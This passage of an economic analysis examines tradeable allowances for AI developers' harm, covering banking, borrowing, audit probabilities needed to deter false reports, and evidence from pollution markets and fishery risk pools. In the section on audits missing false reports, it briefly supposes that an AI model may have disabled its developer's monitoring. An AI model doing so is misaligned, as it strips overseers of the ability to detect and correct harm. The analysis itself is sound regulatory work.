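The table assumes that one year's luck has no effect on the next. Bad years may come in runs, for instance if a new method of attack keeps working until developers find a defence. If each spell of good or bad luck lasted two years, balances would typically stray about 40 percent further from zero. Feng and Zhao find that saving is more valuable in the opposite case, when cost shocks tend to alternate.

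In practice, though, developers wouldn't ignore their balances. Suppose each one cuts its planned harm every year by 5 percent of its debt, or raises it by 5 percent of its savings. The standard deviation of its balance then levels off at about 6.4 allowances instead of growing forever, and the price usually stays between about 97 and 103. Faster repayment would keep balances smaller but make the price less stable.

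Developers have good reason to cut back before they reach the limit. Near the limit, one more bad year could leave everyone short of allowances, so their price rises towards the fine. At the limit, a common shock has the same effect as under yearly allowances.

Simulations suggest that saving can keep most of its benefits for some time even when borrowing is limited. Hasegawa and Salant report that Fell and colleagues compared permits that firms could save, with restricted borrowing, to permits that expired and to a tax. Saving made prices steadier and was better overall than letting permits expire. It did about as well as the tax over the first 10 to 20 years, when firms were less likely to reach the borrowing limit. The simulations modeled uncertain costs, so they support the general idea of a limit but can't show how large it should be when harm is random.

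Careless developers also reach a borrowing limit sooner than unlucky ones. Suppose B skimps on safeguards and causes an average of 12 units of harm a year. Unless it buys allowances, its debt grows by an average of 2 a year, so it will typically reach a limit of 10 in about five years. To stay out of debt, it must buy 2 allowances a year, at a cost of about 200. A careful developer, by contrast, breaks even on average.

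The regulator may want to restrict saving too. After a long run of good luck, A and B might each hold 10 saved allowances and plan to cause 20 units of harm in a single year. The NOx Budget Trading Program discouraged this by making saved permits count for less when firms used more than a certain number of them. The same restriction on AI developers would reduce the danger of a very harmful year, but it would also make saved allowances less valuable and so weaken the incentive to take care in good years.

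### Fewer fines, but perhaps not fewer audits

Innes assumes that the regulator penalizes every shortfall, so his result concerns the cost of imposing sanctions. It doesn't show that the regulator can spend less on finding out how much harm each firm has caused.

The example makes the same assumption, that the regulator knows A caused 12 units of harm when A borrows 2 allowances after a bad year. Suppose it learned this by auditing each developer every year, at a cost of 30 per audit. Saving and borrowing would reduce the average cost of collecting fines from 100 a year to almost nothing, but the regulator would still spend 60 a year on audits. Without audits, A would have little reason to report the 12 units honestly.

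## How many audits would still be needed?

The regulator in the last example audited both developers every year, at a total cost of 60. It could spend less by auditing developers at random and fining false reports heavily enough to make lying unprofitable. The minimum number of audits depends on how much a developer gains by hiding a unit of harm. Saving and borrowing lower that gain in bad years and raise it in good ones.

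Without an audit, the regulator has only the developer's own report of how many allowances it used that year and how many it has left to save. Stranlund, Costello and Chavez (2005), in *Enforcing Emissions Trading when Emissions Permits are Bankable*, work out how to make honest reporting in firms' financial interest with as little monitoring as possible. Stranlund and colleagues restate the conditions for this in their 2011 paper.

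### What a developer gains by lying

Suppose the regulator audits each developer with probability *q*. It fines the developer *g* for each unit of harm missing from its report and *f* for each missing allowance. An allowance usable next year is worth *p* today. In the model, audits always uncover the truth, and developers know the fines and the audit probability and care only about their average profit. They can save allowances but not borrow them.

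A developer with enough allowances has one reason to lie, which is to save more of them. If it leaves out one unit of harm and escapes an audit, it keeps an allowance worth *p*. If the regulator audits it, it loses that allowance and pays *g*. On average, the lie brings in (1 − *q*) × *p* and costs *q* × *g*, so honesty pays if:

*q* ≥ *p* / (*g* + *p*)

A developer that is short of allowances has more to hide. If it admits to a missing allowance, it pays *f* and gives up one of next year's allowances, at a total cost of *f* + *p*. If it hides the shortfall and escapes an audit, it pays nothing. If the regulator audits it, it pays *f* + *p* after all, with *g* on top. Lying therefore costs *q* × (*g* + *f* + *p*) on average, and honesty pays if:

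*q* ≥ (*f* + *p*) / (*g* + *f* + *p*)

If an allowance costs 100 in both years and the interest rate is 5 percent, *p* is about 95. The lowest audit probability that keeps developers honest is then:

| Developer's position | Fine of 300 per unit falsely reported | Fine of 1,000 per unit falsely reported |
|---|---|---|
| Enough allowances | 24% | 9% |
| Short, with a shortfall fine of 25 | 29% | 11% |
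| Short, with a shortfall fine of 400 | 62% | 33% |

The regulator can't tell which developers are short until it audits them, so it has to audit all of them at the higher rate.

A heavier fine for false reports reduces the number of audits needed, but a heavier fine for shortfalls increases it, because firms then pay more when they honestly report a shortfall. In their 2005 paper, Stranlund and colleagues conclude that a high shortfall fine cannot reduce the monitoring needed and may increase it. The sulfur dioxide program could easily set its shortfall fine at many times the price of an allowance because instruments continuously recorded the largest plants' emissions, whereas no instrument measures the harm that AI systems do.

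Too few audits also weaken the incentive to take care. A developer that intends to hide its harm will compare the cost of a safeguard with the average cost of lying, *q* × (*g* + *f* + *p*). If *g* is 300, *f* is 5 and *p* is 95, lying costs an average of 100 at an audit probability of 25 percent but only 50 at 12.5 percent. At the lower probability, a dishonest developer would skip any safeguard that cost more than 50 per unit of harm it prevented, even though each unit of harm costs the public 100.

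### Why not audit rarely and fine heavily?

If hiding a unit of harm saves a developer 100, a fine of 9,900 would make lying unprofitable even if the chance of an audit were 1 percent. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000), a survey of research on enforcement, gives several reasons why regulators can't rely on such fines. The law often caps fines, and the public may think it unfair to punish a few firms very severely. A company also can't pay more than it owns. There is evidence that some large American companies have moved their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets, and an AI developer could do the same.

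Heavier fines also give firms more reason to fight them in court. William Reilly, a former head of the EPA, said that opponents contested four out of five of his decisions there. If lawyers can usually get a fine of 1,000 reduced to 300, the regulator needs the number of audits in the table's middle column.

A regulator can get around some of these limits by holding individuals responsible. Stranlund notes that each source in the sulfur dioxide program must name one person who is responsible for the accuracy of its reports and liable if they are false. The law allows criminal as well as civil penalties. A named executive at an AI developer would have reason to insist on accurate reports even if the company had little to lose.

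### A smaller fine leaves less to hide

Innes shows how saving and borrowing can reduce the fines for shortfalls, and under the audit formulas, smaller fines require fewer audits. Together, these results suggest that saving and borrowing could also reduce the number of audits. Neither model establishes this, because Innes doesn't examine monitoring and the audit model has no random harm. The figures below only illustrate how the two models might fit together.

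Without saving, the regulator needed a shortfall fine *f* of 200, because shared bad luck made allowances scarce in only half of all years. A developer that hides a missing allowance avoids this fine, and it has no later allowance to protect. With a false-report fine *g* of 300, the required audit probability is therefore *f*/(*g* + *f*) = 200/500, or 40 percent.

If developers can save allowances, a shortfall fine of 5 is enough, provided that the developer also gives up a later allowance worth 95. Hiding a unit of harm then spares the developer 100 instead of 200, so the audit probability needed falls to 100/400, or 25 percent. At 30 per audit, auditing the two developers would cost the regulator an average of 15 a year, compared with 24 if allowances couldn't be saved.

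The regulator can't reduce audits much further by cutting the shortfall fine. The fine has to be at least the difference between today's price and *p*, so hiding a missing allowance always saves a developer about as much as buying one would cost.

Borrowing is the case in the formula where *f* is zero. A developer that borrows an allowance pays no fine but owes one allowance later, so it gains as much from lying as a developer with spare allowances, and the audit probability is 24 percent for both. If a run of shared bad luck takes every developer to its borrowing limit, the fine of 200 applies again and the audit probability returns to 40 percent. The regulator can anticipate this because its registry shows how much each developer has borrowed.

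Saving and borrowing allowances may also remove a drawback of relying on self-reports. Heyes describes a 1993 model by Malik in which pollution is random and monitoring is imperfect. When firms have to report their own pollution, the regulator can audit them less often but has to punish them more often, presumably because unlucky firms report exceeding their limits. If those firms could cover the excess with saved or borrowed allowances, the regulator could still audit less often without having to fine them.

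### A saved allowance is worth lying for

The figures of 40 and 25 percent apply to bad years. In a good year, every developer has spare allowances. If these expire, nobody wants to buy them, so a developer gains nothing by under-reporting its harm, and the regulator needs no audits to keep it honest. If developers can save them, each unit of harm a developer hides is worth 95 to it, and the regulator has to audit at a rate of 24 percent.

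Saving allowances could therefore increase the total number of audits. Without saving, a regulator that could tell good years from bad would need an audit rate of 40 percent in half of all years, an average of 20 percent. With saving, it would need a rate of about 25 percent every year. This would raise the average annual cost of audits from 12 to 15.

However, the regulator could not stop auditing whenever all the developers reported a good year, because they would then report one every year. It would need evidence outside the developers' control, such as complaints from victims or the public discovery of a new kind of attack. Without such evidence, it would have to audit at 40 percent every year, and saving would reduce audits after all.

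The number of audits needed also depends on whether developers tend to have many incidents in the same years. If A has few incidents in a year when B has many, A can sell its spare allowances to B before they expire. A can then profit from a false report even without banking, so banking adds less to the temptation to misreport.

False reports in good years also lead to extra harm later. If A and B each hide 2 units, together they save 4 allowances they should have used, which permit 4 more units of harm in a later year. The official accounts still show the developers within the cap. Lappi finds that firms as a group save more permits when some of them cheat. A large stock of saved allowances might therefore mean that developers have been careful, lucky or dishonest.

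With only five developers, all these differences are small in practice. An audit probability of 40 percent means two audits a year on average, and 25 percent means five every four years. Saving allowances would spare the regulator at most three audits every four years. Whether each audit finds what it is meant to find probably matters more.

### When audits miss false reports

An auditor might easily miss an AI incident. The model may have disabled the developer's monitoring, or the developer may never have kept the relevant logs. If an audit finds only half of false reports, the regulator needs twice as many audits. The required audit probability rises from 25 to 50 percent if developers can save allowances, and from 40 to 80 percent if they can't.

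With a shortfall fine of 400, the audit probability needed to deter lying would be about 125 percent, which is impossible. Even if the regulator audited every developer every year, lying would still be profitable unless the fine for a false report rose from 300 to at least 495.

Environmental regulators have sometimes known very little about what firms were doing. Heyes explains that agencies normally list a firm as compliant unless they have shown that it isn't. He cites a 1979 report by the General Accounting Office, the US government's auditor, estimating that only 3 percent of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits were.

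Firms can also make themselves harder to inspect. In Heyes's example, a factory sets up clean areas only to reduce the chance that an inspector looks at a dirty one. In his model, firms spend more on such measures when inspections are more frequent and less when they are more thorough. He therefore favours fewer and more thorough inspections than standard models imply. An AI developer could similarly keep fewer logs, or leave risky work to contractors whose records the auditor never sees. A regulator with five developers could follow Heyes's advice fairly cheaply, since it would do only one or two audits a year.

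Employees can expose some of the false reports that auditors miss. Suppose they expose one false report in ten, whether or not the regulator audits the developer. The required audit probability then falls from 25 to 17 percent if audits catch every false report, and from 50 to 33 percent if they miss half.

### Auditing past offenders more often

In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why American firms mostly obeyed pollution rules even though regulators rarely punished them. Connecticut officials issued notices for about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, according to Heyes. The average penalty was $221.

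Harrington's explanation was that regulators might treat firms differently according to their records. In the simplest version of his model, a firm that passed its last inspection pays no penalty if it fails the next one, but it moves into a second group. Firms in the second group pay the maximum penalty for a violation and return to the first group when they pass an inspection. The chance of returning gives them a reason to comply beyond avoiding the penalty.

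Suppose honest reporting costs a developer 100 a year and the law limits the fine for a false report to 80. If the regulator audits every developer every year and always imposes the fine, every developer will lie, because the fine is lower. Under Harrington's rule, a developer can lie one year without a fine, report honestly the next at a cost of 100, and then return to the first group. This costs it an average of 50 a year, compared with almost 80 if it always lies. It therefore reports honestly half the time, although the regulator never collects a fine.

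The other half of its reports are still false, so this version would suit only an AI regulator that could do no better. Heyes also points out that private lawsuits could undermine the rule, because a firm gains less from the regulator's leniency if its victims can sue.

An AI regulator could instead fine every false report and use a developer's record only to decide how often to audit it. Suppose a developer caught lying has to undergo yearly audits for several years, and the disruption costs it 100. For a developer thinking of hiding one unit of harm, this has the same effect as raising the fine from 300 to 400, so the required audit probability falls from 25 to 20 percent. But the disruption costs the same however much the developer hid, so for one thinking of hiding 10 units, the required probability would fall only to about 24 percent.

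The regulator has less reason to choose which developers to audit based on their technology. In *Endogenous Monitoring and Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System*, Stranlund and Dhanda examine a competitive permit market in which a regulator with a limited budget wants to keep total violations as low as possible. They find that a firm with dirty equipment has no more reason to cheat than one with clean equipment. A firm that installs cleaner equipment pollutes less but also sells the permits it no longer needs, so its shortfall stays the same. The audit formulas above don't depend on a developer's technology either, since they contain only prices and fines.

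This argument is weaker for AI, where a single developer may influence the price of allowances. And if allowances are measured in compute, a false report from the developer with the most dangerous models matters more than the same false report from another developer.

### Honesty that fades as the price rises

When firms can save and borrow permits freely, the permit price rises with interest, so a fixed fine for false reports may stop deterring them. In Lappi's model, a firm that starts to under-report then hides more and more of its pollution. A regulator may therefore be wrong to conclude from several years of honest reports that it has set its fines and audits correctly.

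Suppose an allowance costs 100 today and the price rises by 5 percent a year. The regulator audits 30 percent of reports and charges 300 for each unit falsely reported. Developers do better by reporting honestly as long as an allowance costs less than about 129. The price is just under 128 after five years and 134 after six, so developers will start to lie in the sixth year. After 15 years, the regulator would have to audit about 40 percent of reports to keep them honest.

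In Lappi's model, penalties rise faster than the size of the lie, so firms that cheat start with small amounts. If the scheme lasts long enough, a cheating firm eventually reports no pollution at all. Lappi concedes that a report of zero might prompt an audit. A regulator would have more trouble detecting a false report of zero from an AI developer, because an honest developer may well have no serious incidents in a given year.

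The result changes somewhat if firms can save permits but not borrow them. The value of a permit in today's money can then fall once a firm has used up its saved permits, so a firm that has begun to cheat may become honest again.

Lappi also allows for firms that misjudge the chance of an audit. If the chance is 30 percent but a developer believes it is 15 percent, the developer may lie from the beginning. Lappi therefore recommends that regulators be clear about their enforcement policy. An AI regulator could publish the audit probability without revealing which developers it will audit.

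To solve this problem, Stranlund and colleagues propose in their 2005 paper to tie the fine for false reports to the price of an allowance. If the fine is always three times the price, an audit probability of 25 percent is enough whether an allowance costs 100 or 200. An exchange rate that follows the interest rate would also help, but the price could still rise if the regulator lowered the cap or safeguards became more expensive, so linking the fine to the price would be sensible in any case.

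### What AI auditors will check

The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

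These audits check something different from the audits in the economic models. The law firm Akerman says the auditors will determine whether developers follow their own stated safety protocols. California and New York also require developers to publish safety plans, but in Akerman's view neither state yet has a clear way to check that developers follow them. A developer could follow its plan and still have a harmful year, or ignore it and avoid harm by luck, so an allowance scheme also needs somebody to check how much harm the developer caused.

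An allowance scheme might need few further audits if the Illinois auditors also compared incident reports with the developer's logs. A yearly audit raises *q* to 100 percent, so the remaining uncertainty is whether the auditor would notice a false report. With a fine of 300 and a gain of 100 from hiding a unit, a developer has no financial reason to hide one if the auditor has at least a one-in-four chance of noticing.

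The number of audits needed would depend largely on auditors' access and incentives. Illinois's SB 315 sets rules for auditors' access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). But the developer hires the auditor, so an auditor that finds too many problems may lose a client. The regulator could repeat a few audits each year with its own staff and bar auditors who missed obvious errors.

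The act also makes it easier for employees to expose what an auditor misses. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the act creates confidential channels for employees who raise safety concerns and protects them as whistleblowers.

An allowance scheme could replace some of this checking but not most of it:

| Check | Could allowances replace it? |
|---|---|
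| Does the developer follow its own safety plan? | Partly. For common, moderate harms, the developer pays for the harm whatever its plan says |
| Do its incident reports match its records? | No. The scheme relies on truthful reports |
| Would its monitoring detect an incident? | No. Weak monitoring saves the developer allowances |
| How much compute did it use? | No, if allowances count compute or estimated risk |
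| Is a new model too dangerous to release? | No. Incidents reveal the danger only afterwards |

Checking the developer's monitoring may be the hardest of these tasks. The formulas assume that a developer knows how much harm it has caused and decides whether to admit it. But a developer that never looks for incidents can honestly report that it knows of none. The regulator could fine developers for any harm that reasonable monitoring would have revealed. An auditor could also test the monitoring by staging a harmless incident without warning and checking whether it appears in the developer's next report.

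## What happened when such schemes were tested?

Nobody has yet tried allowances for harm caused by AI, so the evidence comes from laboratory markets, pollution programs and fisheries. Two experiments are most relevant to the argument about saving and audits.

### Random emissions in the laboratory

Cason and Gangadharan ran 16 sessions at Purdue University, each with eight students acting as firms. Sessions lasted 11 to 17 periods, and students earned $26.42 on average. In each period, a firm had to account for 10 units by cutting emissions or holding allowances. The eight firms received 32 allowances in total. Some could cut emissions more cheaply than others, so they had good reason to trade, and in theory the allowance price should have settled at about 90 experimental dollars.

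Each firm's result then changed at random by up to 2 units in either direction, and firms had two minutes to trade again before reporting. These changes were independent across firms in half of the sessions and partly shared in the other half. Firms could save unused allowances in eight of the 16 sessions, while in the rest they expired. Firms could not borrow allowances, although a firm with a known shortfall had that amount deducted from its next allocation and paid a fine.

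The audits followed Harrington's idea of treating past offenders more strictly. Every firm started in a group with a 30 percent chance of an audit and a fine of 60 per unit. A firm that paid a fine moved to a second group, where the chance was 50 percent and the fine 150, and stayed there until an audit found full compliance. At a price of 80, the audit formula shows that deterring a firm with enough allowances from lying requires an audit probability of about 57 percent in the first group and 35 percent in the second. Lying was therefore profitable only in the first group. Cason and Gangadharan, who also allowed for the cost of moving between groups, calculated that this was true at any price from 18 to 132.

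Saving made prices much steadier. The table shows how far the average price moved, in experimental dollars, once firms had learned their luck.

| | Allowances expire | Firms can save |
|---|---|---|
| Independent shocks | 17.56 | 6.18 |
| Common shocks | 27.63 | 10.50 |

When allowances expired, their price collapsed after good luck and soared after bad luck, as expected from Innes's argument. The price jumps shrank by more than 60 percent in both rows.

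However, firms that could save allowances were 11 percent less likely to comply. Average emissions exceeded the target of 32 in all eight sessions with saving, compared with four of the eight without it. The difference is partly because saving lets firms later use spare allowances that would otherwise expire after a lucky period, which raises average emissions. But saving alone cannot push the average above 32, so the excess must have come from violations.

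Cason and Gangadharan found this somewhat puzzling, because a firm doesn't need to bank allowances to cheat. It can sell allowances it needs and then underreport its emissions. The price movements suggest one reason firms did this less often when allowances expired. After a lucky period there were few buyers, so a firm gained very little by hiding a unit of emissions.

An extra unit of emissions from a firm's own bad luck made the firm 7 percent less likely to comply, while an extra unit from bad luck elsewhere in the market made it only 0.8 percent less likely. In theory the two should matter equally, since an unlucky firm can buy allowances at the same price as everyone else. Perhaps some of the students playing the firms couldn't find a seller in two minutes, or resented paying for an accident. Either could happen to an AI developer after an expensive incident.

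These results are a reason for caution about Innes's argument but don't refute it. He assumes that the regulator penalizes every shortfall, whereas firms in the first group had a 70 percent chance of avoiding an audit. The experiment shows the effect of saving allowances when enforcement is too weak to make honesty profitable. In the second group, where honesty was profitable, firms were 28 percent more likely to comply.

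### Small fines and fewer audits

Stranlund and colleagues recruited 72 students at the University of Massachusetts to play firms trading allowances in groups of eight. Firms had a reason to save allowances because the supply would fall from 68 a period to 16 halfway through each six-period round. The experiment tested audits and saving but not random harm, because luck did not affect how much a firm produced.

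A missing allowance cost a firm a fine of 20, about a quarter of the expected price, plus one of its next allowances. The fine rose to 100 in the last period, when there was no later allowance to take. A false report cost 60 per unit throughout. In one version the chance of an audit was 70 percent, slightly more than the theory required. Another version halved it to 35 percent, and a third made cheating impossible. With 1,200 decisions in each of the versions that allowed cheating, the compliance rates were:

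| | 70% chance of an audit | 35% chance of an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Firm held enough allowances | 95.9% | 91.6% |
| Firm reported honestly | 91.8% | 72.6% |

The small shortfall fine worked well, as the theory predicts. Halving the audits then raised the share of false reports from about 8 to 27 percent, but the share of shortfalls only from 4 to 8 percent. Stranlund and colleagues describe nearly all the violations under weak auditing as false reports, though their counts show roughly three false reports for every shortfall. False reports also tended to be larger. Two-thirds hid at least 2 units, while about half the shortfalls were of a single unit.

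With fewer audits, firms produced more than their allowances should have permitted. By the third round of a session, while allowances were plentiful, they produced an estimated 6 units a period more than the 41 they produced when they couldn't cheat. Yet a regulator that watched only prices and its registry of allowances would have noticed little wrong. Prices were only about 5 lower than under strong auditing, and firms saved allowances in the first half of a round and used them in the second, much as they did when cheating was impossible.

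Most students stayed honest even when lying paid. At a price of 70, hiding one unit under weak auditing gained a firm 45.50 on average and cost it 21 in expected fines. (Stranlund and colleagues say the gain was about three times the cost, but they use the lowest fine that their theory called for, 42.43, instead of the 60 they charged. With the actual fine, the gain was about twice the cost.)

The experiment also provided slight evidence that borrowing is risky. Stranlund and colleagues excluded four of the 54 rounds in which students could break the rules, because in each of the four a student owed more allowances than he or she would receive in the next period. Under the rules, such a student was bankrupt and had to sit out the rest of the round. Three of the four cases occurred the first time the students could break the rules, so inexperience was probably the cause. Traders in a new market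 for AI allowances would also be inexperienced, and a bankruptcy there would leave harm uncovered.

### From students to companies

In a laboratory market, unlike a real one, the experimenter knows what every firm did and can count the false reports that a regulator would miss. In 2011, Stranlund and colleagues knew of no study of compliance behaviour in existing permit programs. A laboratory market of eight traders is also about the right size to represent frontier AI.

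But the students had little at stake, since they could not lose a reputation or go to prison. Both experiments also used neutral language, such as "coupons" for allowances, so the students had no reason to think about pollution or its victims. Audits never missed anything, and the worst luck in Cason and Gangadharan's sessions added only 2 units. A company may be more honest than a student because its executives fear prosecution, or less honest because it can pay experts to find loopholes. It is therefore reasonable to expect more false reports when audits become rarer, but not to predict that 27 percent of AI developers' reports would be false.

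The Regional Clean Air Incentives Market, or RECLAIM, is a market in pollution allowances in the Los Angeles area. For EPA's *An Evaluation of the South Coast Air Quality Management District's Regional Clean Air Incentives Market* (2002), researchers interviewed more than 20 people from companies, brokers, regulators and environmental groups. The EPA cautions that the interviewees may not be representative, and the local regulator disagreed with many of their views.

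Some companies lacked the information to trade well, or the staff to make use of it. The chance to sell spare allowances had little influence on whether companies installed cleaner equipment, and one said that such sales weren't part of its business model. This is a problem for Innes's argument, because being able to save allowances encourages care in a good year only if firms value the ones they have left. The companies did resemble the students in that they didn't always comply. RECLAIM's planners had assumed that they would, but the EPA concluded from the events of 2000 and 2001 that firms will break the rules when other economic considerations favour it.

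### Sulfur dioxide and the value of a meter

The American sulfur dioxide market is the best-known example of successful allowance saving. In its first phase, from 1995 to 1999, it covered the 263 highest-emitting generating units. Their owners cut emissions by about twice as much as the cap required and saved the spare allowances for the stricter cap that began in 2000.

The plants could not easily have faked those savings, because instruments measured their emissions continuously. According to *Emissions trading in the U.S.*, a review of six American programs, the instruments added about 7 percent to the cost of complying in the first phase. Calculating emissions from the materials a plant uses would have been cheaper and might have been just as accurate, but environmental groups didn't trust that method. The review argues that continuous measurement helped win support for the market, and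 that disputes over the cheaper method might have raised the cost of trading or damaged the market's credibility.

The review also reports an estimate that trading of all kinds would save firms $20 billion over 13 years, or 57 percent of the cost of complying without it. Only $1.3 billion of this would come from banking allowances for later use, and nearly all the rest from trade between plants. But these firms were banking allowances for a change they had known about for years, so the estimate is weak evidence of how much banking is worth as protection against bad luck.

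An AI regulator could come closest to this model by counting compute in large data centres. The laboratory results suggest that if it counted harm instead, being able to save allowances would tempt developers to under-report.

### RECLAIM and the summer of 2000

RECLAIM began in 1994, and its market for nitrogen oxides had more than 350 participants. The regulator did not let them save allowances because it feared they might use a large stock at once and worsen the city's smog. But it divided them into two groups whose compliance years overlapped by six months, and the groups could trade with each other. This gave each firm some access to allowances from a year that began six months before or after its own.

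In the summer of 2000, demand for electricity in California soared while other states had less power to sell. Old gas-fired plants ran much harder than their owners had planned, and few had installed pollution controls. This common shock meant that the power companies all needed allowances at once. Allowances for 2000 had sold for an average of $4,284 a ton during 1999, but the average rose to almost $45,000 during 2000. At least one buyer paid more than $90,000.

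Emissions exceeded the cap for 2000 by about 3,000 tons, or 20 percent. Allowances from the overlapping years covered nearly two-thirds of the excess, leaving a shortfall of 1,110 tons. Even this very limited saving and borrowing therefore did much of what Innes would expect, although it couldn't hold down the price.

According to South Coast AQMD's *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (2001), RECLAIM's rules required a review once the average price of credits passed $15,000 a ton. In May 2001 AQMD took the power plants out of the market and charged them $15,000 for each ton they emitted above their limits.

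*Emissions trading in the U.S.* concludes that saving allowances could have been an important tool for dealing with such price swings. The EPA came to nearly the opposite view, arguing that if companies could have saved their early surplus, they would have waited even longer to install pollution controls, and the crisis might have destroyed the program. In the first two years, the regulator had issued roughly 40 to 60 percent more allowances than firms needed. An allowance for the current year cost $26 a ton in 1994 and still less than $500 in 1998, when companies were installing controls at about a fifth of the expected rate.

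These views can be reconciled. Saved allowances would have softened the shock of 2000, but many of them would have come from the regulator issuing too many rather than from firms' efforts to pollute less. Suppose AI developers A and B each receive 15 allowances a year but would cause only 10 units of harm each without any extra effort. If they can save allowances, after five years they will together hold 50 spare ones, enough to cover two and a half years of their combined harm. If allowances expire each year, this surplus can't build up. A regulator that is unsure of its first cap may do better to allow saving only after it has seen a year or two of accurate reports.

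The EPA advises regulators who replace fixed limits with trading to expect more inspections and audits at first, perhaps for three years or longer.

### Europe's worthless allowances

The price of the right to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide in the EU fell from €30 on 24 April 2006 to €11.50 by 2 May, according to IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006). Several countries had just published their emissions for 2005, the market's first year, and the figures were well below what traders had expected. The price recovered briefly, then fell again and settled below 20 cents in 2007 (Ifri, *Which lessons have we learned*).

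Firms could not carry allowances from the first phase, which ended in 2007, into the second. There were more first-phase allowances than firms needed, so they ended up almost worthless. *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions* attributes part of the fall in price to decisions by France and Poland to forbid firms from saving allowances for the second phase. Other explanations include over-generous allocations and early efforts to reduce emissions. If firms had expected to use the surplus in the second phase, its price could not have fallen so far below that of second-phase allowances. But the surplus would then have loosened the second cap, as saved allowances might have done in Los Angeles.

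The crash also shows how much a market depends on good information about total use. Traders had guessed at emissions for more than a year before a week of official figures showed they were wrong. Companies' incident reports in California are confidential, so prices in a market for AI harm could jump in a similar way every time the regulator published the total.

The EU's penalty in the first phase was €40 for each missing tonne, and a firm still had to hand over the allowance it lacked. Allowances sold for around €10, so hardly any firm could have gained from a shortfall. Yet the environmental group Bellona reported that the European Commission found 849 installations without enough allowances at the first settlement, although many soon made up the difference. Most of these firms had probably made mistakes or missed the deadline. The later fine of €100 gives firms more reason to be punctual,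 but it doesn't help operators who don't understand how the registry works. An AI regulator could run a practice year before it began to impose fines.

### A brake on old allowances

Cason and Gangadharan found that each saved allowance carried into a period raised that period's emissions by about half a unit. States in the north-eastern US worried about the same effect on a much larger scale when they set up a market for nitrogen oxides in 1999. The gases contribute to summer smog, so a large release in one hot summer could do more damage than the same amount spread over several.

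The states let power plants save allowances but discounted them when the stock was large. Plants could use saved allowances at full value up to 10 percent of the year's cap, and beyond that they needed two for each ton. Suppose A and B, in an AI market, have a joint cap of 20 and have saved another 20 allowances. Without the rule, they could cause 40 units of harm in a single year. Under the rule, the first 2 saved allowances would cover 2 units and the other 18 would cover 9, so they could cause at most 31.

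The discount didn't stop firms from saving allowances. *Emissions trading in the U.S.* reports emissions of about 175,000 tons in the eight participating states, about 20 percent fewer than the allowances issued. In *The NOx Budget Trading Program*, Napolitano, Stevens and colleagues (2007), who worked at the EPA, say that such regional markets can achieve compliance results similar to those for sulfur dioxide.

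Cason and Gangadharan suggest that such a discount might also make firms more honest, but they didn't test this. The audit formula supports their suggestion. If the fine for a false report is 300, reducing the value of an allowance saved by hiding harm from 95 to 47.50 lowers the necessary audit probability from 24 to 14 percent.

### Fishing boats and very rare bad luck

Power plants emit pollution all the time, and luck only changes the amount. Serious AI incidents are more like bycatch on the US Pacific coast, where a fishing boat sometimes catches protected fish by accident while looking for other species. Boats there must also hold quota for the protected fish, which they can trade.

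*Developing Risk Pools to Work within Bycatch Quota Constraints* mentions fishermen whose annual bycatch quota was less than a single fish. One unlucky haul could put them far over it. The Nature Conservancy's *Collective Fishing Agreements Benefit Both Groundfish and Fishermen* (2019) explains that going over the limit could be ruinously expensive, and that too much bycatch could lead the government to close the whole fishery.

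An ordinary quota market works badly when bycatch is highly uncertain. Holland and Jannot (2012) point out in *Bycatch risk pools for the US West Coast Groundfish Fishery* that the demand for quota and its price are then highly uncertain too. Fishermen with spare quota may also refuse to sell it in case they have an accident the following week. *Managing Rare Bycatch Events in the Pacific Groundfish Trawl Fishery* suggests that some form of insurance may be more useful than a market. Many fishermen therefore formed risk pools, in which members combine their quota and anyone who has an accident can draw on it.

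#### How much a pool can cover

Suppose a boat has a 5 percent chance each season of catching 10 protected fish and otherwise catches none. The regulator gives it quota for its average catch, which is half a fish per season. If the boat catches 10, it is short by 9.5 fish, or 19 seasons' worth of quota.

Forty such boats acting alone would have a combined shortage averaging 19 fish a season. Pooling their quota would let them cover two accidents a season and reduce the average shortage to about 5 fish.

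Five boats gain much less. Their combined quota is 2.5 fish a season, and a single accident uses up four seasons' worth. Pooling reduces their average shortage only from 2.4 fish to 1.9, about a fifth. When bad luck was frequent and moderate, trade among five developers removed about 60 percent of the shortfall. If AI incidents are rare and severe, five developers can't protect one another nearly as well, whether they trade or form a pool, and would have to rely mainly on saving and borrowing.

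#### Keeping members careful

A pool also weakens each member's reason to take care. In a pool of 40, a careless skipper bears about a fortieth of the loss from catching an extra protected fish. Pools deal with this by telling members how to fish. The Whiting Mothership Cooperative's *Final Report on the 2020 Pacific Whiting Fishery* (2021) lists measures that include closing areas with a history of high bycatch, restricting night fishing and requiring a test haul whenever boats move to new grounds. The cooperative releases its bycatch quota in seasonal portions, so that an early accident can't use up the whole year's supply. It can also punish a boat whose bycatch rate is too high.

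According to *Reducing bycatch through a risk pool* (2018), a voluntary pool in California reduced bycatch, improved compliance and lowered its members' financial risk. The result is encouraging, but careful fishermen may have been the most willing to join. Nature Conservancy researchers and representatives of local fishing associations co-wrote their account of this kind of agreement, so it isn't an independent assessment.

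AI developers could form a similar pool and insist on common safeguards. They would understand one another's technology better than most government auditors do, and each would lose allowances if another were careless. But they are rivals with secrets to protect, and since every reported incident would use up shared allowances, they would all have an interest in reporting fewer.

Fishermen have less opportunity to conceal bycatch, because government-certified observers on the boats record what they catch. Members of another whiting cooperative, PWCC, also send their catch data to a private company, which warns captains about areas with high bycatch in time to avoid them. The government closes the whiting fishery if the fleet catches more than 14,500 Chinook salmon, a limit that no pool can share out or postpone.

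## What if the incident rate is not known?

In the examples so far, the regulator knew the risk in advance. Developers A and B each planned for 10 units of harm a year, and each fishing boat had a 5 percent chance of an accident. An AI regulator has to estimate the incident rate, the expected number of incidents in a year, from a short and incomplete record.

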